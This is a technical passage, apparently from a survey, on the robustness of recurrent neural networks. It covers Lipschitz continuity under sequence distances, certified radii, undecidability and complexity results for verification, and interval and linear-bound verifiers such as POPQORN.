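Under the common-subsequence distance, every other sequence is at least 1/(n + 1) away from a sequence x of n elements, so every function is continuous. A sequence no longer than x shares at most n − 1 elements with it and is therefore at least 1/n away. A longer sequence, with m elements, shares at most n and is at least 1 − n/m away, which is no less than 1/(n + 1) because m is at least n + 1. For example, a network that returns zero for sequences of even length and a million for sequences of odd length is continuous.

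Even more of the definitions hold trivially under the Levenshtein distance. Different sequences are always at least 1 apart, so every function is uniformly continuous, and every function with outputs between 0 and 1 is 1-Lipschitz. A Lipschitz constant is informative only if it is well below the range of the output. With K = 0.1, for example, moving the output from 0 to 1 takes at least ten edits.

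Labels have the opposite problem. When inputs are real-valued and compared step by step, only a network that gives every input the same label passes, as the previous section explained. The same holds on any connected input space, meaning one that cannot be split into two parts with every point of each part at a positive distance from the other part.

There are two common ways around this. Brau and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition to the scores, which can change gradually even where the label changes abruptly. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) keeps the condition on labels but lets the network abstain. Any two inputs within δ of each other must get the same label, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. A strip of abstentions at least δ wide then separates the classes. A network that always abstains also meets this condition, so training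 has to keep the abstentions away from real data.

Dantsin and Wolpert use rational inputs, and the rational numbers are not connected. Their model of an RNN can take one number and return 1 if it is above √2 and 0 otherwise, by checking whether the square of a positive input is greater than 2. Since √2 is irrational, every input is some positive distance from it, and all inputs closer to that input than this distance get the same label. The network is therefore continuous at every input. But 1.41421356 and 1.41421357 get different labels, and there are such pairs arbitrarily close together.

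Uniform continuity rules out the threshold at √2 in exact arithmetic, but not on a computer. A fixed number format can represent only finitely many inputs of a given length, so there is a smallest gap between them and every function on them is uniformly continuous. The Lipschitz constant K still shows the problem, because it must be at least 100 million for these two inputs alone.

### The last reading and the average

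Under the common-subsequence distance, uniform continuity and Lipschitz constants distinguish between networks. Take two networks whose inputs are non-empty sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, one returning the last element and the other the average. The small network with a = 0 returns the last element. An RNN can compute the average by keeping a running sum and a count and dividing at the end.

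Returning the last element of a sequence is not uniformly continuous. The longest common subsequence of n zeros and the same n zeros followed by a 1 has n elements, so the distance between the two sequences is 1 − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which is as small as we like for large n. Their last elements are 0 and 1, so no single δ works for ε = 0.5.

For the average, let x and x' have lengths n ≤ m and a longest common subsequence of length ℓ whose elements add up to S. The distance is d = 1 − ℓ/m. The unmatched elements of x add up to between 0 and n − ℓ, and those of x' to between 0 and m − ℓ. Therefore

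```
avg(x) − avg(x')  ≤  (S + n − ℓ)/n − S/m  ≤  1 − ℓ/m  =  d
avg(x') − avg(x)  ≤  (S + m − ℓ)/m − S/n  ≤  (m − ℓ)/m  =  d
```

The middle expression is largest at S = ℓ in the top line and at S = 0 in the bottom line. The average is therefore 1-Lipschitz. A cruder proof bounds the effects of the different lengths and the unmatched elements separately, adds the two bounds, and shows only that the average is 2-Lipschitz.

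With the same inputs, the summing network and the one with a = 0.9 compare as follows:

| Network | Per-step maximum, all lengths | Common subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| Last element (a = 0) | 1-Lipschitz | Continuous, not uniformly |
| Fading memory (a = 0.9) | 10-Lipschitz | Continuous, not uniformly |
| Sum (a = 1) | Continuous, not uniformly | Continuous, not uniformly |
| Average | 1-Lipschitz | 1-Lipschitz |

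A fading memory protects a network against small errors at every step, but it also gives a single recent element a large influence on the output, however long the sequence is. The network is therefore not uniformly continuous under the common-subsequence distance.

A network can fail this test without being defective. A signal of n zeros and the same signal with one spike are at distance 1/n, so any network that reliably detects a single spike also fails. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are separated by a minimum distance, some score function with limited slopes near the data classifies all of it correctly and robustly. Signals with and without a spike are separated in this way under the per-step maximum, but under the common-subsequence distance their separation approaches zero as the signals get longer.

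### From a margin to a certified radius

A Lipschitz constant for the scores also gives a guarantee about the label. Suppose the scores F(x) have Lipschitz constant L, with the Euclidean norm on the scores, and class y wins at x by a margin M over the runner-up. Move to an input x' at distance d. Let u be the change in the score of y, and v the change in the score of some other class. Then

```
√(u² + v²)  ≤  ‖F(x') − F(x)‖  ≤  L·d
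|u| + |v|   ≤  √2 · √(u² + v²)  ≤  √2·L·d
```

The lead of y over the other class shrinks by at most |u| + |v|, so y still wins as long as √2·L·d is less than M. The label is therefore the same for every input closer than

```
certified radius = M / (√2·L)
```

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 2, the radius is 0.8/(√2 · 2), or about 0.28. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the rival score rises by equal amounts. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this formula for the Euclidean norm, and Brau and colleagues give a version for other norms. With the maximum norm on the scores, each score can move by the full L·d, so the factor is 2.

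The derivation does not require a norm on the inputs, so it also works for edit distances. If the Lipschitz constant L is 0.1 per edit and the margin is 0.8, the radius is about 5.7, so making up to five edits does not change the label.

The certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest input with a different label. One reason is that the formula bounds two scores separately, although only their difference matters. For example, if a network computes the scores 10h + 0.5 and 9h from a hidden value h, then √2·L is about 19 with respect to h, but the difference between the scores, h + 0.5, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) bounds the differences directly. At a radius of 1.58, the naive method certified barely 1% of a set of handwritten digits, while the direct bounds,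 together with a better way of estimating them, certified a significant portion.

The larger loss usually comes from L, since exact constants are hard to compute and verifiers use upper bounds instead. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the losses on an ordinarily trained image network, using a similar formula. Their bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Replacing that slope with the steepest one near each image increased the radius by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest successful attack they found was 1.82 times that radius. All three factors are estimates, because a search can miss steeper slopes and smaller attacks, but they suggest that a better bound on L would help far more than a better formula.

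An L that is too small is worse, because it makes the radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for this calculation were unsound in some circumstances. Many of them used power iteration, which approximates the largest stretching factor of a matrix but does not guarantee an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof that its certificates are correct.

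### What robustness at tested inputs leaves open

A verifier's proof that the label is locally robust at each of 10,000 test sequences, with a per-step radius of 0.1, does not yield a Lipschitz constant for the scores. For example, if the winning class leads by 1 + 0.5·sin(1,000,000·x), where x is one of the readings, the lead never drops below 0.5 and the label never changes, but the slope reaches 500,000. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves more generally that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small training loss at a point, and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant around it. The steepness becomes a problem if someone later moves the alarm threshold into the range where the score oscillates.

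The 10,000 proofs also do not cover a new sequence outside the tested balls. If each sequence has 50 readings between 0 and 1, one ball fills at most 0.2^50, or about 10^−35, of the space of possible inputs, and all 10,000 together fill at most about 10^−31. Real sequences resemble each other, so a new one is more likely to land in a tested ball than these volumes suggest, but this is not guaranteed. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that there is no formal description of which balls are relevant, so researchers use the ones around test inputs.

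If the 10,000 test sequences are a random sample and all of them pass, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.97% of sequences from the same source would pass. That estimate no longer applies if the source changes or an attacker picks the sequence.

With a global Lipschitz constant L, the user can compute a certified radius for a new sequence by running the network on it once and dividing the margin by √2·L. The radius may be close to zero, but it is valid for that sequence. Because a certified label can still be wrong, Brau and colleagues, like most others in the field, report the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius.

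A local Lipschitz constant limits the slope only within a ball around one input. It is never larger than the global constant, so it can certify a larger radius, up to the radius of the ball, but it has to be computed anew for every input. Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same labels and can be certified at the same radius with a single global constant. Training may not find that classifier, and the theorem does not improve the guarantee for an existing network.

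Verifiers that prove a global property without using a Lipschitz constant have so far handled much smaller networks than local verifiers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) studies a global property that covers only inputs on which the network is sufficiently confident. Earlier tools for that property could handle networks of at most tens of neurons, while local verifiers handle thousands.

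## Which versions of the property an algorithm can decide

An algorithm decides a property if, for every network, it stops and correctly answers whether the property holds. For some versions of robustness, no such algorithm exists, even with unlimited time and memory. For others, one exists, but every known algorithm can take exponentially long. Which case applies depends on what counts as an RNN, how long the sequences may get, how many digits the network keeps, and which distance measures the disturbance.

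### Rice's theorem for RNN machines

A property of a program is extensional if it depends only on the function the program computes. For example, whether a sorting program puts every list in order is extensional, but its running time is not, since a fast and a slow program can return the same lists. Robustness is extensional because its definitions refer only to inputs and outputs.

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide an extensional property of ordinary computer programs unless the property is trivial, which means that every program has it or none does. This follows from the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every program M, whether M ever stops. For example, suppose an algorithm could decide whether a program computes a continuous function. We could write a new program that first runs M, discards the result, and then returns 1 if its own input is positive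 and 0 otherwise. If M stops, the output of the new program jumps at zero, so the function is not continuous. If M never stops, the new program never returns anything, and a function with no outputs counts as continuous. Running the algorithm on the new program would therefore decide whether M stops, so the algorithm cannot exist.

Dantsin and Wolpert proved the same for RNNs, which they define as a kind of machine. An RNN machine has an endless row of registers, each empty or holding a natural number, and a finite list of instructions. An instruction can add two vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, apply ReLU, set a register to zero, raise or lower a register by 1, or stop the machine. When an instruction cannot run, for example because it would lower a register already at zero, the machine jumps to another place in the list, which makes loops and if-then decisions possible. A fraction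 takes up three registers, for its sign, numerator and denominator. The registers hold the input sequence at the start and the output sequence when the machine stops, if it ever does.

The proof shows that RNN machines and ordinary programs can simulate each other. Dantsin and Wolpert number all finite sequences of vectors, so that a machine that maps sequences to sequences becomes a program that maps numbers to numbers. An ordinary program can simulate any RNN machine because the vector instructions are arithmetic on fractions. An RNN machine can simulate any ordinary program because its four instructions without vectors are those of the abacus machine, a simple model of a computer that can compute everything an ordinary program can. An algorithm can carry out both translations, so a method for deciding a nontrivial extensional property of RNN machines would also decide one of ordinary programs,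 which Rice's theorem rules out.

An RNN machine can imitate a program without its matrix and ReLU instructions, so the theorem would still hold if they were removed. The result depends on the jumps and unbounded registers, not on anything specific to neural networks.

The halting argument above relies on a program that may never return an output, but continuity is undecidable even for machines that always stop. One such machine reads a number x and returns 0 if x is zero or negative. If x is positive, it runs M for 1/x steps, rounded up, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if not. If M never stops, the output is always 0, so the function is continuous. If M stops after 1,000 steps, the output is 1 for every x between 0 and 0.001, so the function jumps at zero. An algorithm that decided continuity would therefore also decide whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every M.

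### What a trained network lacks

The machine in the last example runs longer as x gets closer to zero. A trained RNN cannot do that, because it applies the same update once per element and stops when the sequence ends. Dantsin and Wolpert note that their theorem does not rule out algorithms that handle restricted classes of RNNs.

Local robustness under the per-step maximum is decidable for a plain ReLU network with rational weights and a fixed horizon. Each hidden unit is either on or off at each step. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a region with flat sides. Linear programming can then find the lowest and highest outputs in that region. The small network has 2³ = 8 patterns over three steps, so at most eight such calculations determine whether its output can fall below 0.3 in a given ball.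 With n units and T steps there are up to 2^(nT) patterns, so although the method is guaranteed to finish, it usually takes too long in practice. All these networks are continuous, so no algorithm is needed to decide continuity.

The theorem also requires the property to be nontrivial. Continuity under the common-subsequence distance is trivial, because every sequence is isolated and every function is therefore continuous. An algorithm that always answers "yes" decides it. However, Dantsin and Wolpert's definition for this distance also requires each output to be a sequence of t vectors with n entries. A machine that returns anything else lacks the property, so the property as they define it is nontrivial and hence undecidable. This undecidability comes only from the difficulty of telling whether a machine's outputs have the right form, which is unrelated to insertions and deletions.

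Uniform continuity, which they mention as an alternative, holds for some machines under this distance and fails for others. Consider a machine that reads a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and runs one step of M for each element. At the end, it returns the last element if M has stopped and 0 otherwise. If M never stops, the output is always 0, so the machine is uniformly continuous. If M stops, the machine returns the last element of every long enough sequence, which is not uniformly continuous. An algorithm that decided uniform continuity for these machines would therefore decide whether M stops, which no algorithm can do in general. The machine does a fixed amount of work per element, as an RNN does, and needs only enough memory to run M.

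### Machines with finitely many states

A finite-state transducer has only a finite set of states and no such memory. It reads a word one letter at a time and writes zero or more letters at each step. Henzinger and colleagues asked when an algorithm can decide whether a transducer is K-Lipschitz robust, or K-robust for short. They measure inputs and outputs with generalized Manhattan distances, which refine the Hamming distance by giving each pair of differing letters its own penalty.

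The opening example uses two machines. The first, which appeared earlier as an example of a spreading error, repeats the first letter of its input for the rest of the word. The second takes the same inputs and replaces every a with b and every b with a.

| Input | Output of the first machine | Output of the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| aaaa | aaaa | bbbb |
| baaa | bbbb | abbb |
| Distance between the outputs | 4 | 1 |

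Every difference counts as 1 here, so the inputs are 1 apart. The first machine is not K-robust for any K, because its error grows with the length of the word. The second machine is 1-robust.

An algorithm can check this by running two copies of a machine side by side, one on each word. Each step scores K times the input penalty minus the output penalty, and the machine violates K-robustness exactly when some pair of runs has a negative total. For the first machine with K = 3, the first step reads a and b and writes a and b, so it scores 3 − 1 = 2. In every later step, both copies read the same letter but write different letters, which scores −1. The total is negative after four letters. A larger K only delays this, because the step with the negative score can repeat forever. For the second machine, the first step scores K − 1 and all later steps score 0, so the total is never negative if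 K is at least 1. Since there are finitely many pairs of states, looking for a negative total is a shortest-path problem, which takes polynomial time.

An algorithm can decide the property for synchronized transducers, whose output stays within a fixed number of letters of their input, apart from a limited set of endings. These include every machine that writes exactly one letter for each letter it reads. The distances must also come from finite-state devices that add up weights and give each pair of words one unambiguous value. Sums of penalties qualify, as do discounted sums, in which later letters count less. If the device may take the lowest value among several calculations, the problem becomes undecidable. An edit distance is the lowest total among many alignments, so the theorem does not cover it.

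Without synchronization, K-robustness is undecidable even for deterministic transducers. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve for every list of word pairs. Given such a list, the problem is to decide whether there is a sequence of these pairs whose first words, joined in order, form the same string as their second words. For example, with the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking the first pair and then the second gives aba both ways.

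Henzinger and colleagues build a transducer that reads a sequence of pair numbers and writes either the first words or the second words of those pairs, depending on a mark on the input, followed by an end sign. They set the penalties so that the two outputs are farther apart than the two inputs exactly when the outputs spell the same word. The distance between the inputs is the total length of all the words plus 1 for the end sign, which in the example is (1 + 2) + (2 + 1) + 1 = 7. Both outputs are aba and an end sign, with different marks. Each pair of equal letters with different marks adds 2 to the distance, so the outputs are 8 apart and the transducer is not 1-robust. With only the first pair, the outputs are a and ab, each with its end sign, and both distances are 4, which 1-robustness allows. An algorithm that decides 1-robustness would therefore solve Post's problem.

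The difficulty is that one output can get arbitrarily far ahead of the other, and a finite set of states cannot track the gap. Deciding whether some K works is easier. If all penalties are finite, an algorithm can decide this and, when such a K exists, compute one, though it may be much larger than necessary.

A quantized RNN, which stores every number in a fixed number of bits, is also a finite-state machine. It reads one element and writes one output per step, so it is synchronized, and K-robustness is decidable when distances are sums of absolute differences. The algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states, but a GRU with 32 hidden units of 8 bits each can have 2^256 states, or about 10^77, and the algorithm works with pairs of them. A practical method therefore needs a much smaller automaton that behaves like the network.

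### Robustness as reachability

A network that computes with exact fractions has infinitely many possible states, even if it has only a few hidden units. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a very small ReLU network N applied repeatedly to its own output, x_{k+1} = N(x_k). Each layer of N has at most four units, and the state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. The reachability problem is to decide whether any point in a given starting region ever enters a given target region.

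A robustness query is a reachability query. The starting region is a ball around the given input, which is a box under the maximum norm, and the target region contains the outputs with a wrong label. The network is robust at that input exactly when no point of the ball reaches the target. Bournez and colleagues give the complexity for three ways of limiting the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps T | Complexity of reachability |
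|---|---|
| Written in unary, as T marks | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample to robustness, a starting point that reaches the target. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no polynomial-time algorithm for them exists unless P = NP. NEXP allows exponentially long proofs, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Writing the number of steps in unary corresponds to unrolling the network, where a run of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 copies of it. In binary, the number 1,000 needs only ten digits, and each further digit doubles the range of step counts that can be written.

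The hardness proofs store the memory of a computer in the digits of a single number. Bournez and colleagues write this number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 bit and 3 for each 1 bit. The bits 0, 1, 1 become 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. A number that starts with the digit 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, a continuous function can tell the first bit. This would not work in binary, where 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number but start with different bits. To move on to the next bit, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the first digit. In the example this gives 4 × 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4. Siegelmann and Sontag had used such codes in the 1990s to show that recurrent networks can run any program.

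A way to handle the rest of the starting region was still missing. Most numbers in a box encode nothing, but one of them might reach the target by accident. In the new construction, the fourth number in the state becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to zero. The target region contains only states where this number is zero, so only valid computations can reach it.

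These networks receive no input after the start, so the theorem concerns disturbances of the initial state, not of a sequence of readings. The hardness still carries over to ordinary RNNs, because an RNN can ignore its inputs after the first and can imitate the layers of N by giving each layer its own group of hidden units, though this takes more units and more steps. With a unary horizon the problem is also no harder than NP, because the unrolled network is an ordinary feed-forward network. Proving local robustness of a ReLU RNN over a horizon of T steps is therefore coNP-complete, which means that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. In all three cases, estimating the lowest output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is as hard as the exact problem.

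Exact verification may be undecidable for LSTMs and GRUs, which use tanh and the sigmoid function. Whether it is decidable depends on unproved hypotheses about equations with exponentials. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a tolerance δ. The algorithm must return "yes" if some point gets within δ of the target and "no" if every point stays more than 2δ away, and it may return either answer in between. This version is NP-complete when the horizon is written in unary, once the layers have six units.

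Two versions of robustness are undecidable for ordinary ReLU RNNs with exact arithmetic, because these networks can store a program's memory in digits. The first is uniform continuity under the common-subsequence distance, since such an RNN can simulate the machine that runs M and then returns the last element. The second is local robustness under dynamic time warping with no limit on the warping. The ball around the one-element sequence (1) contains (1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and every longer repetition, all at distance zero. Suppose the network ignores its inputs, runs M, and changes its label once M has stopped. The label is then the same throughout the ball only if M never stops. The same argument applies to the ERP distance, because inserting zeros adds nothing to the distance.

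Under the Levenshtein distance, a ball of radius r around a sequence of n elements contains no sequence longer than n + r. The alignment distance and the common-subsequence distance with a radius below 1 also limit the length. Local robustness is then decidable for ReLU networks with rational weights, because an algorithm has only finitely many lengths and edit patterns to check. It is also decidable for these networks under dynamic time warping if the warping is limited to w steps.

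### Expansion and noise

The network of Bournez and colleagues multiplies a number by 4 each time it moves to the next bit, so an error of one in a million in the initial state grows past 1 after ten moves. The networks in the hardness proofs are therefore extremely sensitive to disturbances. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that reachability gets easier if the network never increases distances. The bounds for sequences of any length rely on contraction, a stronger condition.

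Noise at every step would also destroy a memory stored in ever finer digits. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers systems of the form x_{k+1} = f(x_k) in which an error smaller than ε can occur at every step. She calls a system robust if the exact system reaches every point that the noisy system can reach for all ε > 0. Reachability is decidable for robust systems because one of two searches must succeed. The first follows the exact system to see if it reaches the target. The second tries smaller and smaller values of ε to find one at which even the noisy system cannot reach the target.

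The memory this takes depends on how small ε has to be. Suppose errors below 2^(−q(n)) make no difference for points that take n digits to write down, where q is a polynomial. For well-behaved functions f on a bounded box, reachability is then in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. Earlier work established this upper bound, and Blanc proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is also as hard as any problem in that class.

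"Robust" here describes how a system responds to errors in its own steps. Neither this property nor robustness to input changes implies the other. With a = 1 and no further input, the small network keeps its state forever, so a change of 0.1 at the start remains 0.1 and the Lipschitz constant is 1. But errors of any size, repeated often enough, can add up to move the state anywhere, so the system is not robust in Blanc's sense. Conversely, consider the rule on the numbers from 0 to 1 that sends everything below 0.5 to 0 and everything else to 1. Small errors cannot move a state from 0 to 1 or back, so this system is robust in her sense. But it sends 0.4999 to 0 and 0.5 to 1, so it is not robust to small input changes.

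### Networks that read an input at every step

In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied recurrent networks that do read new input at every step. Each layer of a state-space model updates its state by

```
h_t = gate(x_t) · h_{t-1} + inc(x_t)
```

and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. The satisfiability problem asks whether the model accepts any word at all, over a finite alphabet. If accepting means raising an alarm, a "no" proves that the label is the same for every possible input, the most extreme form of robustness.

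Satisfiability is undecidable with exact arithmetic, even if the recurrence never amplifies its state. The proof starts from a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can raise by 1, lower by 1 and test for zero. The input word lists the moves of a claimed run. The model adds up the changes to each counter and checks that every move is legal, for example that no move lowers a counter already at zero. It accepts the word only if the run is valid and ends in the final state. An accepted word therefore exists exactly when the Minsky machine stops, which no algorithm can decide. Every gate in this construction multiplies the old state by 0, 1/4 or 1, so limiting how much the recurrence amplifies its state is not enough to make satisfiability decidable when input keeps arriving and the sequence can have any length.

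Alsmann and Lange distinguish models with a fixed gate from models with a diagonal gate, which scales each coordinate separately and can depend on the input:

| Restriction | Fixed gate | Diagonal gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bound on the length, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bound on the length, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
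| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

Limiting precision to a number of bits that grows logarithmically with sequence length does not make the property decidable. A counter can never exceed the number of steps, so a run of a million steps needs only 20 bits per counter, and the model can still check it exactly. For the property to be decidable, the number of bits must stay the same however long the sequence gets.

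With a constant number of bits, the model has finitely many states. If it accepts a very long word, it must pass through the same state twice, and cutting out the letters in between gives a shorter word that it also accepts. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if a model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits per number accepts any word, it accepts one of at most 2^(2Ldb) letters. For two layers, 16 dimensions and 8 bits, that is 2^512. An algorithm can guess such a word one letter at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter, so it needs little memory but may run for a very long time. For diagonal gates, the problem is PSPACE-complete with six or more bits, so only rounding to fewer bits could make it easier.

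The same search works for a quantized RNN. To check (δ, ε)-robustness under the per-step maximum, an algorithm guesses two sequences in parallel, keeps their readings within δ of each other, and looks for a step at which the outputs are more than ε apart. For the GRU with 32 units of 8 bits, it has to store two hidden states, 512 bits in total, and a counter. A list of all pairs of states would have about 10^154 entries.

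A verifier could also count the inputs that violate a property, instead of only checking whether any does. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the hardness of this counting problem on 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true. For every formula, one can quickly build a network whose output is positive exactly at the inputs that encode a solution. An algorithm that counts violations could therefore count the formula's solutions.

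### The exact Lipschitz constant

The smallest possible Lipschitz constant would give the largest certified radius that the margin formula allows, but it is also hard to compute. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding it is NP-hard for the Euclidean norm, even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. An RNN that runs for one step is such a network:

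```
y_1 = W_out ReLU(W_x x_1 + b)
```

The problem is therefore NP-hard for RNNs with a horizon of one step. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to other norms, including the maximum norm.

Froese and colleagues report that, for networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. An RNN can reproduce such a network in two steps if one group of hidden units reads the input, a second group reads only the first group's values from the previous step, and the output depends only on the second group. The output after two steps is then a function of x_1 with two hidden layers, and we can choose the weights of each layer freely. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a Lipschitz bound within a factor of 2, or even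 1,000, of the true constant for every RNN.

One might hope that the problem gets easier when the input is a single number, but depth alone makes it hard. Consider the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

```
g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1),   for x between 0 and 1
```

An RNN with two hidden units can apply g once per step, so its output after T steps is a zigzag of 2^T straight pieces, each with slope 2^T or −2^T. Because all the pieces are equally steep, the Lipschitz constant is simply 2^T. But a network can also use its pieces to represent every assignment of n true-or-false variables, and finding the steepest piece then amounts to finding the best assignment. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) uses this idea to prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within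 a factor of 22/21 of the Lipschitz constant, even for a deep ReLU network with one input and one output.

Henzinger and colleagues can nevertheless decide in polynomial time whether some piecewise-linear functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most K. They represent each function as a transducer that reads and writes numbers digit by digit. This is compatible with the hardness result for ReLU networks because the time is polynomial in the size of the transducer. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm converts every ReLU network into such a transducer, and the transducer may need exponentially more states than the network has weights.

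Special structure can make the problem easy. If a in the small network is not negative, an input has the most influence when every unit is on, and the Lipschitz constant under the per-step maximum is 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1). The function is then also convex in its inputs. Froese and colleagues show more generally that an algorithm can compute a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant in polynomial time if its architecture guarantees convexity and the distance is the sum of absolute differences.

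For general ReLU networks, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact local Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. The program has an on-off variable for each ReLU unit, and the solver searches for the combination with the steepest slope. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but such solvers are usually much faster. An RNN with 100 hidden units and 50 steps would have up to 5,000 of these variables. The solver can stop early and return an upper bound on the constant, which is enough for a sound proof of robustness.

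## Proving local robustness by bounding every reachable state

Deciding local robustness exactly is coNP-complete even for a fixed number of steps, so most verifiers for recurrent networks approximate. At each step they compute a set that is easy to describe and contains every hidden state the network can reach from the ball of allowed inputs. If every state in the final set gives the right label, the network is robust on that ball. If some states in the set give a wrong label, the verifier can't determine whether the network is robust, because the network may never reach those states. Such a verifier is sound but not complete, and it is more useful when its sets contain fewer unreachable states.

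### Intervals

The simplest set is an interval for each hidden unit. For the small network with a = 0.9, the inputs (1, −0.5, 0.2) and a per-step radius of 0.1, the intervals are:

```
x_1 in [0.9, 1.1]       h_1 in [0.9, 1.1]
x_2 in [−0.6, −0.4]     h_2 in [0.9·0.9 − 0.6,  0.9·1.1 − 0.4]  = [0.21, 0.59]
x_3 in [0.1, 0.3]       h_3 in [0.9·0.21 + 0.1, 0.9·0.59 + 0.3] = [0.289, 0.831]
```

All the values are positive, so ReLU has no effect. The last interval is exact, because the lowest inputs produce 0.289 and the highest produce 0.831. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

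Intervals work this well here because there is a single hidden unit with a positive weight. With several units, intervals don't capture how the units' values are correlated. Suppose two units u and v both copy the first input x, which lies in [0.9, 1.1]. If a unit at the next step computes u − v, its true value is always 0. Interval arithmetic instead returns [−0.2, 0.2], because it subtracts the largest v from the smallest u to get the lower bound and the smallest v from the largest u to get the upper bound.

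A recurrent network can repeat this loss at every step. Take two units whose joint state rotates by 45 degrees per step around the point (10, 10), far enough from zero that ReLU has no effect. If both units start within 0.1 of 10, they always stay within about 0.14 of it, because rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the centre. But the intervals describe an upright square, and each new square has to enclose the previous one after it rotates, so the intervals widen by a factor of √2 per step. After ten steps they allow values between 6.8 and 13.2.

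### Lines around each activation

POPQORN, the 2019 method of Ko and colleagues, keeps the correlations by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. It needs lines that enclose each activation function. Let y be the value that enters a ReLU, and suppose y lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU returns y, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Only an interval that crosses zero needs an approximation:

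```
s·y  ≤  ReLU(y)  ≤  s·(y − l),     where s = u/(u − l)
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower one runs parallel to it through the origin. The vertical gap between them is −l·u/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the interval's width.

The curve of tanh bends downwards for positive y and upwards for negative y. When y stays positive, the line between the two end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For y between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, tanh(y) lies between 0.443y + 0.240 and 0.420y + 0.342. When y stays negative, the line between the end points lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. When the interval crosses zero, the upper line usually starts at the left end of the curve and touches it on the positive side, while the lower line usually starts at the right end and touches it on the negative side.

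### Substituting backwards through time

To get a ReLU that crosses zero, change the first input of the small network to 0.5. Then h_1 lies in [0.4, 0.6], and the value entering the second ReLU, y_2 = 0.9·h_1 + x_2, lies in [−0.24, 0.14]. The slope s is 0.14/0.38, or about 0.368. The verifier starts from the output and replaces each hidden value by its upper line and then by its definition, until only inputs remain:

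```
h_3 = 0.9·h_2 + x_3
    ≤ 0.9·(0.368·y_2 + 0.088) + x_3
    = 0.332·y_2 + x_3 + 0.080
    = 0.298·x_1 + 0.332·x_2 + x_3 + 0.080
```

At the original inputs, the last line equals 0.263. Moving each input by up to 0.1 adds at most 0.1 × (0.298 + 0.332 + 1) = 0.163, so the output is at most 0.426. When a hidden value has a negative coefficient, the upper bound on the output uses that unit's lower line instead.

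In general the inputs are vectors, and the result has the form c_1·x_1 + … + c_T·x_T plus a constant. If each input can move by at most ε in the p-norm, the largest possible increase is

```
ε·(‖c_1‖_q + … + ‖c_T‖_q),     where 1/p + 1/q = 1
```

This is Hölder's inequality, and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. Suppose the coefficients at one step are (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. The output can rise by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 if each of the two readings can move by 0.1, but by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if the two together can move by a Euclidean distance of 0.1. The radius can also differ from step to step. Ko and colleagues used this to certify a radius for one frame at a time, with all other frames fixed, which shows where a sequence is most fragile.

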